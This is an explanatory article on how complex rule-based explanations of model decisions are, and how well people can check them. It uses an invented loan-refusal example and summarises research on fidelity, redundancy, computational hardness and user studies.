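# Complexity and human checking of rule-based explanations of model decisions

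## What a rule-based explanation is and what can be checked in it

A rule-based explanation states a model's decision logic as if-then rules. A model is a program that takes facts about a case (the inputs) and returns an output, such as approving or refusing a loan. Developers usually train models on past cases, and the result is often a black box, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as a function that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rules are appealing because people can read them and compare them with a case. There is also legal pressure to explain decisions, because clauses in the European Union's data protection regulation give people, to some extent, a right to an explanation of the logic behind automated decisions. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) note in *A Survey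 Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* that legal scholars disagree about how far those clauses reach.

Someone has to supply the rules, and someone else has to check them. What the checker can verify depends on how the rules combine and on whether they are the model itself or only approximate it.

### One loan refusal in three formats

Take an invented lender with three rules:

- R1: if the applicant has two or more missed payments and an income under 30,000, refuse.
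- R2: if the applicant's debt ratio is over 40%, refuse.
- R3: if the applicant has a "stable job" and no missed payments, approve.

"Stable job" means 24 months of employment or a public-sector contract. The output is refuse when rules conflict and approve when no rule applies. The applicant has missed two payments, has an income of 28,000 and a debt ratio of 45%, and has been employed for 30 months.

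Each rule pairs a condition with an output, and a rule "fires" when its condition is true of the case. R1 and R2 fire for this applicant. R3 does not fire because the applicant's missed payments make its condition false, even though 30 months is long enough to count as a stable job. The output is "refuse".

A decision set is an unordered collection of rules in which several rules may apply to the same case. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, define it formally. A case that satisfies exactly one rule gets that rule's output, a case that satisfies none gets a default, and a case that satisfies more than one goes to a tie-breaking function. In their experiments, the default or the tie-breaker decided between 14% and 22% of cases, so an explanation that leaves them out is missing part of the logic. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, add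 that if rules with different outputs can apply to the same case and nothing resolves the conflict, the set does not define a single output for every case.

Rules overlap when more than one applies to the same case. The overlap is harmless for this applicant because R1 and R2 agree, but it matters for someone with a stable job, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 45%. That person would be approved under R3 alone, but R2 also applies, and its refusal overrides the approval. So a reader can't safely interpret R3 by itself, even though the set has no official order. *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022) reports this problem in most methods presented as learning unordered rules. They impose an implicit order, so the reader has to check the higher-ranked rules before trusting a lower one.

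Under the lender's conventions, R3 never changes a decision. Whenever it fires, either R2 also fires and refusal takes priority, or no rule refuses and the default would have approved the applicant anyway. Nothing on the page marks R3 as redundant, so the reader has to work this out.

A rule list is an ordered chain of if, else-if and else rules in which the first match decides. The lender's would be: if two or more missed payments and income under 30,000, refuse; else if debt ratio over 40%, refuse; else approve. A reader checking this applicant can stop at the first rule. Later rules are harder to read because each applies only if no rule above it matched. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec show a medical list whose third rule, for diabetes, applies only to patients who match neither the first rule (respiratory illness, smoker, 50 or over) nor the second (risk of depression), though its text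 mentions only body-mass index and age.

A decision tree arranges the tests as branching questions, and each path from the first question to an end point is a rule. The lender's tree could begin by refusing applicants whose debt ratio is over 40%. Of the others, it would approve those with fewer than two missed payments. It would refuse the remaining applicants if their income is under 30,000 and approve them if not. Each applicant fits exactly one of these four paths, so the tree needs no convention for conflicts. A rule set, however, needs some voting scheme to combine the labels of overlapping rules, as Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025) set out in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*.

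The three formats have the same expressive power, and here they give identical outputs for every possible applicant, but they show this applicant different reasons for her refusal. The set shows two grounds, the first matching rule in the list shows her missed payments and income, and the path through the tree shows only her debt ratio.

### Rules that are the model and rules that approximate it

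If the lender's computer runs only these rules, the rules are the model. If it runs a neural network, the rules can only approximate that network, and they are often called a surrogate. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. The developer collects or generates inputs, records the original model's output for each, and fits a simple model to those pairs. This step does not use data on whether past borrowers repaid, because the surrogate is meant to reproduce the original model's outputs, including its errors.

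Fidelity measures how well the imitation works. It is the share of cases in which the explanation gives the same output as the model it explains. For an explanation $h$, a model $t$ and a collection of cases $E$, the definition in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) comes to

$$\mathrm{Fid}(h,t) = \frac{|\{e \in E : h(e) = t(e)\}|}{|E|}$$

Suppose the lender tries R1 to R3 on 1,000 old applications and they match the network on 920, so their fidelity on those applications is 92%. Accuracy is different because it compares outputs with what actually happened. Fidelity could also change with a different mix of applicants. Our applicant can't tell from the 92% whether her application is among the 80 mismatches, which might be scattered at random or might all come from nurses on public-sector contracts.

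Rudin argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so an approximation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust such an explanation or the black box it explains. That seems right for a person who has only a single decision and cannot tell whether the explanation is wrong in that case. An auditor who can query the model and look for where the mismatches cluster is in a better position.

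Rudin's other objection applies even when fidelity is high. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not use race explicitly. Race correlates with both in the American data, so a surrogate could reproduce the outputs fairly well with a rule based on race, but it would misstate the grounds for the model's predictions. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on outputs, from internal fidelity, which is agreement on the process that produced them. External fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity. "Fidelity" without an adjective nearly always means external fidelity.

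Rudin proposes building a model that people can read instead of approximating one that is too complex to follow. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool then widely used in US courts that uses more than 130 factors. Where a readable model is accurate enough, there is no approximation whose fidelity has to be checked. The argument is strongest for tabular data with meaningful features, such as the data in a loan application.

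Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation sets out the model's logic for every possible case, while a local one gives the reasons for a single decision or for cases close to it. "Debt ratio over 40%: refuse" is a good local explanation of our applicant's refusal, but it would mislead her if she took it for a global one. If she lowered her debt ratio to 35%, R1 would still apply and she would be refused again.

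The local version gives her a shorter explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues show that a surrogate that has to imitate the black box only in a small region can be simpler at the same fidelity, or more faithful at the same complexity. However, it has less coverage, meaning that the explanation applies to a narrower range of cases. Their evidence comes mostly from toy datasets, but one result should worry anyone who supplies local explanations. They fitted simple linear surrogates around one case and varied the radius of the region. As the region shrank, the weight on one of the two inputs went from positive to negative, so the choice of radius determined whether the explanation showed that input raising or lowering the model's output for the same case.

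### Four checks on the same refusal

The applicant, or an adviser acting for her, now has the rules, her own data and the refusal, and might want to check at least four things.

The easiest thing to check is consistency, meaning whether the refusal follows from the stated rules and the input. Here it does, and either R1 or R2 alone would have been enough. Each supplies what logicians call a sufficient reason, a minimal set of input values that fixes the output. Checking consistency requires no knowledge of lending and no access to the lender's computer. Two related checks also work from the rules and the input. Simulation means working out from the rules what the model will output, without seeing the answer first. A counterfactual question asks whether the output would change if one input were different. For example, an income of 31,000 would not change the refusal, because R2 still fires.

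Reading these rules is not enough to check their fidelity, that is, whether the lender's model follows them. That requires the model's outputs on many cases, which the lender has and the applicant does not. Her own case agrees with the rules, but it would also agree if the network had refused her because of her postcode. Even when the lender says that the rules are the model, somebody with access has to confirm that the software in use matches the published version.

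The rules also cannot show whether the prediction was correct, that is, whether the applicant would have defaulted. The lender refused the loan, so nobody will find out, and the inputs could not have settled it beforehand. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine two bank loan applications with identical features and the same prediction, where one borrower defaults and the other repays. Whatever separates those borrowers lies outside the data, and therefore outside any rules written in terms of the data. Fok and Weld contrast this with a program that claims a maze has a way out and draws the path, which anyone can trace to confirm the claim. Rules for a loan decision give the reader no comparable way to confirm the prediction.

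The last thing to check is reasonableness, which is whether the model's grounds are acceptable for the decision it made. An adviser might accept R2 as ordinary prudence but object to R1, under which two missed payments count against someone earning 28,000 and not against someone earning 31,000. The rules make this difference visible, but deciding whether it is acceptable requires knowledge of lending and the law, and some view of what lenders owe applicants. It also depends on internal fidelity, because if the network's real grounds were different, the adviser has been judging the wrong ones.

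A decision can be reasonable without being correct, and vice versa. Fok and Weld describe recommendations that are "plausible but wrong", where a credible reason supports a bad decision, and others that are right for the wrong reason. Refusing our applicant because of a 45% debt ratio might be defensible even if she would have repaid in full.

Researchers use "verification" for more than one of these checks, which makes their results easy to misread. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) timed people working through rules about the tastes and ailments of imaginary aliens, and used the term for the consistency check. Fok and Weld use it for the correctness check. Rules could therefore help people verify outputs quickly and accurately in Lage's sense without helping a loan officer judge who will default.

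All four checks are easier with three rules than with thirty, but the supplier may need more rules to describe the model accurately and completely. Suppose the lender's network tolerates debt ratios up to 50% for public-sector staff. R2 then gives the wrong output for some of them, and an added exception would raise fidelity. Further rules could extend the explanation to kinds of applicant that it does not yet cover. But the reader has to understand every addition, test it against the case and reconcile it with the other rules. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, call fidelity and interpretability competing objectives, where the first "favors details and nuances" and the second simplicity. High fidelity can require long rules. When Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of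 Black Box Models*, approximated a five-layer neural network trained to diagnose depression, their method needed an average of ten conditions per rule to reach about 80% fidelity, and the rival methods needed at least twenty. Some rules, such as R3, add nothing, so some explanations can be shortened without loss. Readers also differ in how much detail they can handle. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues suggest that someone facing an imminent disaster needs a simple explanation, while someone processing a loan may have time for a longer and more complete one.

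## Why longer and more tangled rules take more work to check

To check the loan refusal against R1 to R3, a reader has to find the rules that mention the applicant's details, test their conditions, look up what "stable job" means, settle any conflict between rules and read off the output. Researchers have proposed counts for most of these steps. A developer can compute these counts without recruiting readers, but they describe the text and its logic and are only a proxy for effort. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but notes that the formulas researchers use measure various kinds of size.

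### A count for each step

Most of the formulas for rules come from Lakkaraju and Caruana, who wrote them for two-level decision sets. In these sets, an outer condition picks out a group of cases, such as public-sector staff, and inner rules decide the cases in that group. The lender's set has no outer conditions, so simpler versions of the formulas are enough. Let $M$ be the number of rules and $s_i$ the condition of rule $i$. The width of a condition is the number of predicates in it, where a predicate is a single test such as "debt ratio over 40%".

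Finding the relevant rules takes longer when there are more of them:

$$\text{size}(R) = M = 3$$

In a decision set, any rule might apply, so the reader has to consider all three. Cases that no rule covers take the most work to check. An applicant with one missed payment, an income of 50,000 and a debt ratio of 30% gets the default approval, and the reader can confirm this only by checking that none of the rules applies.

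The same input may also appear in several places. In a two-level set, feature overlap counts the features that an outer condition $q$ shares with the inner conditions. With $F(\cdot)$ for the features that a condition mentions,

$$\text{featureoverlap}(R) = \sum_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \bigl|F(q)\cap F(s_i)\bigr|$$

A flat set of rules contains nothing that this formula counts. The nearest equivalent is to count the features that each pair of rules shares. The count for the lender's rules is 1 because R1 and R3 both mention missed payments, so the reader has to look up missed payments twice.

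Two measures cover the testing of conditions:

$$\text{maxwidth}(R) = \max_i\, \text{width}(s_i) = 2 \qquad\quad \text{numpreds}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{width}(s_i) = 2+1+2 = 5$$

Maximum width is the number of predicates in the longest single condition, and total predicates is the number in the whole set. In a two-level set, the maximum applies to outer and inner conditions separately, so a rule with five predicates in each has a maximum width of five even though the reader has to check ten. Papers also count predicates differently, so their figures are not always comparable. Subhash and colleagues count the feature, the operator and the value as separate predicates, which would give R1 a width of six instead of two.

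The totals also don't show how many tests a particular reader makes. Our applicant has missed payments, so a reader who starts R3 with "no missed payments" can discard the rule at once, but one who starts with "stable job" has to look up the definition and compare 30 months with 24 before finding that the rule fails.

"Stable job" is a cognitive chunk. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, use that term for a combination of inputs, joined by "and" and "or", that may recur through a rule set. The chunk is explicit if it has a name and a definition, and implicit if the rules spell it out wherever they need it. The lender's set has one explicit chunk. Its other counts depend on how the lender words R3, even though the logic stays the same:

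| Wording of R3 | Rules | Maximum width | Total predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stable job" named and defined separately | 3 | 2 | 5, plus 2 in the definition |
| The two alternatives written out inside R3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One rule for each alternative | 4 | 2 | 7 |

A developer who looked only at maximum width and the predicates in the rules would choose the first version, because the definition sits outside the rules and isn't counted. A name saves reading only if the rules use it often enough. If a chunk has $m$ conditions and appears $n$ times, the reader has $n + m$ items to read when it is named and $n \times m$ when it is spelled out each time. A two-condition chunk like "stable job" must therefore appear at least three times before naming it saves reading, and the lender uses it once.

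Conflicts are next. The usual measure is rule overlap, which takes each pair of rules and counts the cases in a dataset $D$ that satisfy both:

$$\text{ruleoverlap}(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j \neq i} \bigl|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } s_i \text{ and } s_j\}\bigr|$$

Suppose the data consist of our applicant, who satisfies R1 and R2, and the person with a stable job, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 45%, who satisfies R2 and R3. The overlap is 4, because the formula counts each pair of rules in both orders. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) describes the measure in words as the number of extra rules that apply, which would be 2 here. The gap widens when a case satisfies more rules. For example, a case that satisfies three rules has two extra rules but adds 6 to the overlap.

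The formula also gives both people the same weight, although only the second needs the tie-breaking convention. In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) call overlap positive when the rules agree on the output and negative when they disagree. They also ask whether any possible case could satisfy both rules, whereas the formula counts only cases in the data. This matters because, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out, a set with no overlap in its data can still produce a conflict for the next applicant. Of the two pairs with opposing outputs in the lender's set, only R2 and R3 have negative overlap. R1 and R3 can never fire together, since nobody has both two missed payments and none.

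The measures above ignore the work of reading a rule's output. This is trivial when the output is "refuse" or "approve", but takes more work when the rule recommends a combination of treatments. Lage and colleagues lengthened the outputs of their rules rather than the conditions, because readers could scan conditions quickly for the relevant terms but had to process the whole output to find the right answer.

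### Memory, learning and search

Lage and colleagues cite three well-known findings in psychology as reasons to expect these features to slow people down. None comes from studies of people checking printed rules, and each applies only partly to that task.

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, and that one item may be a chunk with several parts. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. By analogy, "stable job" should be easier to remember than "24 months of employment or a public-sector contract". Because the rules stay on the page, the reader has to remember only the state of the work so far, for instance that R1 and R2 have fired and R3 is still open. Miller's limit therefore does not mean that an explanation can have at most seven rules.

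The analogy with chunking also has a weakness, because CIA helps people who already know it, but readers have to learn the lender's definition before the name is useful. Until then, the name's everyday meaning may mislead them, since a public-sector employee who started last week has a "stable job" under this definition. Lage and colleagues expected named chunks to help, but people took longer with them than with chunks written out in the rules. They suggest that the extra definitions made the set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. More familiar or more frequently used concepts might give a different result.

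Jacob Feldman's work from 2000 concerns concept learning. He found that the difficulty of learning a concept follows its Boolean complexity, which is the length of the shortest logical formula equivalent to it. The lender's concept of a refusal has a complexity of three:

$$(\text{missed payments} \geq 2 \,\wedge\, \text{income} < 30{,}000) \,\vee\, \text{debt ratio} > 40\%$$

R3 never changes a decision, so it does not appear in the shortest formula. Feldman's measure therefore leaves out two of the five predicates the reader sees, as well as the definition of "stable job". His participants learned concepts from examples, so the shortest formula was a reasonable guide to what they had to discover. Someone checking a printed explanation has to read the formula the supplier chose, and may not notice that a shorter one exists. Boolean complexity is therefore a better guide to how hard the policy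 is to learn than to how long this version takes to check.

Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade's 1980 theory of attention holds that, in a visual search, people can find an item that differs from its surroundings in one feature without inspecting the others one by one. When the target differs only in a combination of features, they have to check the candidates in turn. Lage and colleagues use this theory to predict that repeated terms will slow readers, who must scan every line where a relevant input appears. But reading sentences is very different from searching a visual display, and in their own experiments repetition had no statistically significant effect on response time. Repetition, or feature overlap, therefore has weak support as a measure of effort. Rule overlap has a separate justification, because a reader who misses a conflict between rules can get the output wrong.

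### The rule that fired may not be the reason

Even a reader who gets every step right may misunderstand the reason for the output, because the natural explanation, the rule that fired, can be incomplete or contain irrelevant conditions.

The exact notion is the sufficient reason, which R1 and R2 each supply for our applicant's refusal. Let $v$ be the case, $\kappa$ the model and $c$ its output. In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's definition, a set of inputs $X$ is sufficient if fixing those inputs guarantees the output whatever the others are:

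$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i \in X} x_i = v_i\Bigr] \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

It is a sufficient reason if, in addition, removing any input from $X$ breaks the guarantee. The same case can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths.

If our applicant raises her income to 35,000, R1 no longer applies but R2 still does, so the decision doesn't change. The rule list would have led her to think that a higher income was enough, because it shows her only the first reason.

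To reverse the decision, she has to make sure neither reason applies. She must bring her debt ratio down to 40% or less, and also either raise her income to 30,000 or have fewer than two missed payments. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev state that, in general, every minimal set of changes contains at least one input from each sufficient reason. A supplier who gives all the sufficient reasons therefore also gives the reader enough to work out the possible remedies.

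The reasons depend on the tie-breaking convention as much as on the rules. Suppose the lender kept R1 to R3 unchanged but resolved conflicts in favor of approval. A debt ratio of 45% would no longer be enough for a refusal, because the lender would approve someone with a stable job and no missed payments under R3. The applicant's missed payments would then be part of both sufficient reasons, and clearing them would be enough to get her the loan.

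An approval can be more confusing. For example, an applicant might have a stable job, no missed payments, an income of 28,000 and a debt ratio of 30%. R3 fires, but the only sufficient reason for the approval is the clean payment record together with the debt ratio. R3 omits the debt ratio and includes the stable job, which is unnecessary.

Decision trees have no overlapping rules, but their paths can contain conditions that make no difference. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, give a clean example with four yes-or-no inputs and the function

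$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = (x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)$$

A tree that tests the inputs in order takes the case 1, 0, 1, 1 down a path with four conditions, $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, $x_3=1$ and $x_4=1$, and outputs 1. A reader can find which conditions matter by checking the four paths that end in 0, each of which requires either $x_3=0$ or $x_4=0$. Fixing $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 1 therefore rules out all four, so the first two inputs are irrelevant. The condition $x_2=0$ is especially misleading, because changing $x_2$ to 1 would only add a second reason for the same output.

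Deleting a node cannot repair this tree, because every node is needed to compute the function. The problem also grows with the number of inputs. With $n$ inputs in pairs, some paths have $n$ conditions, while the sufficient reason still has two.

The lender's tree has the same fault on a small scale. If our applicant lowers her debt ratio to 35%, her path becomes "debt ratio not over 40%, two or more missed payments, income under 30,000: refuse". The first condition reads as though moderate debt had counted against her, but she would have been refused at any debt ratio.

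In a rule list, the rule that fired can both omit an input that matters and include one that does not. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's example begins with four rules:

- If $x_1$ and $x_3$, output 1.
- Else if $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$, output 0.
- Else if not $x_1$ but $x_3$, output 1.
- Else if $x_4$ and $x_6$, output 0.

When $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_6$ are true and the other inputs are false, the second rule fires. Its conditions do not guarantee the output, because turning on $x_1$ and $x_3$ would trigger the first rule instead. One sufficient reason for the output is that $x_3$ is false and $x_4$ and $x_6$ are true. This reason includes $x_3$ even though the second rule does not mention it. The second rule does require $x_2$, but the reason can omit it because without $x_2$ the case would fall through to the fourth rule and get the same output. To find this reason, the reader has to check the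 rules after the match as well as those before it.

### How often this happens in practice

To test whether these examples were unusual, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured redundancy in models trained on public datasets. For trees, they took the path as the explanation a person would give. For lists, they took the conditions of the rule that fired, plus one failed condition from each earlier rule. They then calculated the share of conditions that software could remove while still guaranteeing the output. Average redundancy varied widely between datasets, reaching about 60% in the worst ones for trees from the commercial tool Interpretable AI and about 50% for lists from the rule learner CN2. They also found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary in a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease.

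Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found paths with redundant conditions even in trees that are provably optimal and sparse. They argue, plausibly, that superfluous conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter, but they did not test this with doctors. A redundant path is still correct in the sense that its conditions guarantee the output. Someone who only wants to confirm that the output follows from the tree can use it, although they will check some conditions unnecessarily.

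Siala and colleagues identified when a reader can safely take the fired rule as the reason for an output, for rules whose conditions fix inputs at particular values. If the fired rule cannot conflict with any rule for a different output, its conditions are sufficient for the output. If the rule set has no negative overlap and the fired rule has no redundant conditions, those conditions are a sufficient reason, which a person can read directly from the rule.

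They then tested whether standard tools produce rules like that. Mostly the tools do not, although they fail in different ways:

- Orange, a data-mining toolkit, produced decision sets with an average of 175 rules. About half of the pairs with opposing outputs had negative overlap. Redundant conditions were rare.
- Boomer, which learns rules by boosting, had negative overlap in 99% of opposing pairs. Boosting combines many rules for accuracy and exploits overlap to do so.
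- Scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, produced classification trees without overlap but with many redundant conditions. All 175 trees that the analysis finished within an hour had some that other paths with the same output made unnecessary, on average a third of their conditions. The corresponding average for Interpretable AI's optimised trees was 10%, among the 135 of 177 trees that had any.

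The Orange figure means that, for half of the pairs of opposing rules, some possible input satisfies both rules. It does not mean that half of all cases produce a conflict, and many of those inputs may never occur. Still, if 175 rules divide evenly between two outputs, half of the opposing pairs is about 3,800 potential conflicts, far too many to check by hand. The rules were short, with the longest having about three conditions on average, so measuring maximum width would not have revealed the problem.

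Local explanations can conflict too. Siala and colleagues generated Anchors, rules meant to give sufficient conditions for a single prediction of a black box, and compared those for different people. Between 0.25% and 9.4% of pairs of rules with opposing predictions overlapped, depending on the dataset and model, with the highest rate for a model that predicts bad loans. Two borrowers could each receive a rule that looks sufficient, while a third matches both and cannot tell which applies.

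### How hard it is to find the reasons by hand

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that a model is comprehensible only if a person can inspect it and find a sufficient reason for a decision without software. They conclude, partly on mathematical grounds, that decision trees, lists and sets all fail to meet this standard.

Deciding whether any change to the inputs could alter the output of a decision list is NP-complete. For problems of this kind, anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a decision list. The puzzle is to satisfy a set of clauses all at once, where each clause needs at least one of its statements to be true. The list has an extra input $z$, which can be on or off. When $z$ is on, one rule per clause outputs 0 if that clause fails, and a final rule outputs 1 if none fail. The reader starts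 from a case where $z$ is off and the output is 0. The only way to get a 1 is to turn $z$ on and satisfy every clause, so anyone who can always tell whether the output can change can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva published a proof in 2021 that finding a single sufficient reason in a list is hard. Siala and colleagues rely on this proof, and so do Marques-Silva and Ignatiev in another paper. The task is easier for a tree, because one can try dropping each condition and check the paths to other outputs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev think the bookkeeping for trees would still be too much for most people, but they did not ask anyone to try it.

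These results concern questions about every possible input. Checking that one output follows from the rules is much easier, because the reader goes through the conditions once and the work grows roughly in line with the total number of predicates. The same is true of a specific counterfactual question, such as "what if her income were 31,000?" Open questions are harder, such as which facts were enough to produce the output, or what she could change to get a different one. A person can check single outputs quickly and accurately and still be unable to answer open questions.

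Worst-case hardness is also a poor guide to the work of checking a short explanation. It describes how the work can grow as lists get longer, for lists built to be difficult. The lender's refusals depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether there are two or more missed payments, whether income is under 30,000 and whether the debt ratio is over 40%. That makes eight combinations, five of which lead to refusal, and an adviser could write them all down in a few minutes. Ten such facts would make 1,024 combinations, and twenty would make more than a million. Readers can often take shortcuts, so the number of combinations is only an upper limit on the work. Finding the point where ordinary readers begin to fail requires experiments, because a proof of NP-completeness cannot establish it.

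In Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's experiments, a solver took no more than a small fraction of a second per case to remove the redundant conditions, even though the task is hard in theory for lists. The lender could therefore compute both of our applicant's reasons and print them beside the rules. Her adviser would then only have to confirm them by checking that R1 and R2 each fire and that refusal takes priority in any conflict.

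## What happened when people checked an output against the rules

Experiments can measure how much longer a check takes with ten rules instead of three, or with several defined terms like "stable job". Most earlier user studies compared one format with another, such as decision tables with trees. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems*, used only decision sets and varied one kind of complexity at a time. Lage and colleagues extended the design a year later. Both papers come from the same group at Harvard and Google, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

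### Recipes and medicines for aliens

Both teams wrote their questions about imaginary aliens so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. A machine learning system had supposedly worked out what each alien likes to eat in various situations, in the recipe setting, or which drugs suit each alien's symptoms, in the medicine setting. The researchers wanted the recipe setting to feel familiar and harmless and the medicine setting unfamiliar and risky, but the questions had the same logical structure in both. Every question involved a new alien, so participants could not reuse what they had learned from the last one.

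One question in the 2018 recipe setting was roughly as follows. It is the weekend, and the alien is coughing. One line of the explanation defines "windy" as checking the news or coughing, and another lists fruit and grains as the output for a windy weekend. The system has recommended some ingredients, and a dictionary on the same screen shows which foods count as fruit and which as grains. The participant has to recognize that coughing counts as "windy", find the line for a windy weekend, read its output and look up the recommended ingredients in the dictionary.

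The researchers asked whether the recommendation was good, but this amounted to asking whether it was consistent with the rules, because the rules were the only information about the alien's tastes. Half of the recommendations were consistent with the rules, so guessing would have been correct about 50% of the time.

The researchers varied three kinds of complexity. Size was the number of lines and terms in each output. Cognitive chunks varied in number and in whether they were explicit (named) or implicit (spelled out). Repetition was how often the alien's own situation or symptoms appeared in the rules. Each participant saw only one kind of complexity in one setting, so each study had six experiments.

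| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 600 | 900 |
| People analysed | 452 | 367 |
| Tasks | Consistency checks | Simulation, consistency checks, counterfactual questions |
| Lines | 2, 6 or 10 | 2, 5 or 10 |
| Terms in each output | 2 or 5 | 2 or 5 |
| Cognitive chunks | 1 to 5 | 1, 3 or 5 |
| Repetitions | 1 to 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Rating scale | 1 to 10 | 1 to 5 |

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The researchers told them to put accuracy first and speed second, then recorded how long each answer took, whether it was right and how the participant rated the explanation. Lage and colleagues reported in 2019 that participants earned $3 and took 19 minutes on average. In that time, after a tutorial and some practice, they answered 12 to 18 questions, so a typical question took around a minute.

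### What an extra line or concept costs

The researchers used regressions to estimate how many extra seconds people took for each addition. Asterisks mark the effects that stay significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests (30 in 2018 and 66 in 2019).

| Change in the explanation | 2018 recipes | 2018 medicine | 2019 recipes | 2019 medicine |
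|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8* | +3.3* | +1.0 | +1.2* |
| One more term in each output | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4* |
| One more cognitive chunk | +8.4* | +4.6* | +5.9* | +6.0* |
| Chunks implicit instead of explicit | −15.3* | −11.8* | −7.9* | −13.0* |
| One more repetition | +2.4* | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |

Going from 2 lines to 10 adds about 30 seconds to a reader's time in the recipe setting and 26 in the medicine setting by the 2018 estimates, but only 8 and 9 seconds by the 2019 estimates.

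Two differences between the studies could explain part of this gap. In the 2019 size experiments, every input appeared three times regardless of the explanation's length, so longer explanations did not give readers more mentions of the alien's details to follow up. Narayanan and colleagues report no such restriction in theirs, and their longer explanations may have contained more lines that looked relevant. The 2019 study also excluded a much larger share of recruits for failing practice questions, which probably left people who were quicker at this kind of logic.

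By these estimates, if the lender added an exception to R2 for public-sector staff, an adviser would need perhaps one to four more seconds to check our applicant's case. Each day, a clerk who checks 200 refusals would need 3 to 13 more minutes. The estimates cannot safely be applied to very long rule sets, though. At the same extra time per line, one of the 175-rule sets that the Orange toolkit produced would take 3 to 11 minutes longer to check than a set of two rules, but neither team tested a set nearly that long, and readers might skim, lose their place or give up well before the end.

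In all four columns, an added cognitive chunk burdened participants more than an added line. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants could skim lines irrelevant to their alien, but the researchers made every chunk necessary for the answer. Each new chunk therefore added a step of reasoning as well as text. A definition that the reader can ignore might be no more of a burden than any other line.

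Explicit chunks slowed people down in both studies, although both teams had expected them to save time. Part of the reason is that each named chunk needs a line to define it. The 2018 explanations had three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. Based on how much time each line added in that study, three lines account for about 11 of the 15 extra seconds in the recipe setting and 10 of the 12 in the medicine setting. In the 2019 study, where each line added less time, the added lines account for only 3 of the 8 extra seconds and 4 of the 13. Narayanan and colleagues also thought the effect was larger than the added lines could explain.

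In the 2019 design, each chunk appeared only twice in the rules, so naming a two-condition chunk like "stable job" saved no reading. The named version also makes readers go from the rule to the definition and back. The results give a supplier good reason to write out a short condition that the rules use once or twice, but they are weaker evidence against naming a longer condition that appears in ten rules.

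People took about 1 to 2.4 seconds longer for each extra repetition of a term, and only the effect for recipes in the 2018 study was significant. Lage and colleagues conclude that developers who try to keep the lines of a decision set from sharing terms might do better to focus on length and new concepts. That seems right for terms that only recur. However, neither team varied how often rules with different outputs applied to the same case, so the advice does not extend to conflicts between rules.

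The asterisks for 2019 follow the paper's results table, which its text contradicts. In the text, the effects of lines and output terms on time are significant only in the recipe setting, but in the table they are significant only in the medicine setting. The text and tables disagree in the same way in three other places, including the result on whether participants preferred implicit chunks.

The tables are probably right. Estimates from fewer people have wider margins of error, and the margins implied by the results table fit the number of people listed for each setting. In the repetition experiments, for example, the margin on the ratings is about 16% wider for medicine, which had 52 participants, than for recipes, which had 70, as those numbers predict. This inference from the published figures would fail if the labels had been swapped in both tables. Whether the tables are right matters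 little in practice, because the estimated extra time per line is about one second in both settings.

### Counterfactual questions were harder than longer rules

In the 2019 study, each participant answered three kinds of question. For the simulation question, they saw the alien's details and the rules and recommended a suitable meal or drug. The consistency check was the same as in 2018. For the counterfactual question, the researchers changed one detail, for example from "hoarse" to "anxious", and asked whether the treatment's effectiveness would change.

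Simulation was the quickest task. Depending on the experiment, consistency checks took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation, and counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer. In the size experiments, counterfactual questions took 14 seconds longer in the recipe setting and 21 in the medicine setting. Going from the shortest explanation to the longest, a difference of eight lines, added only 8 and 9 seconds in those experiments, so the type of question affected response time more than the length of the explanation did.

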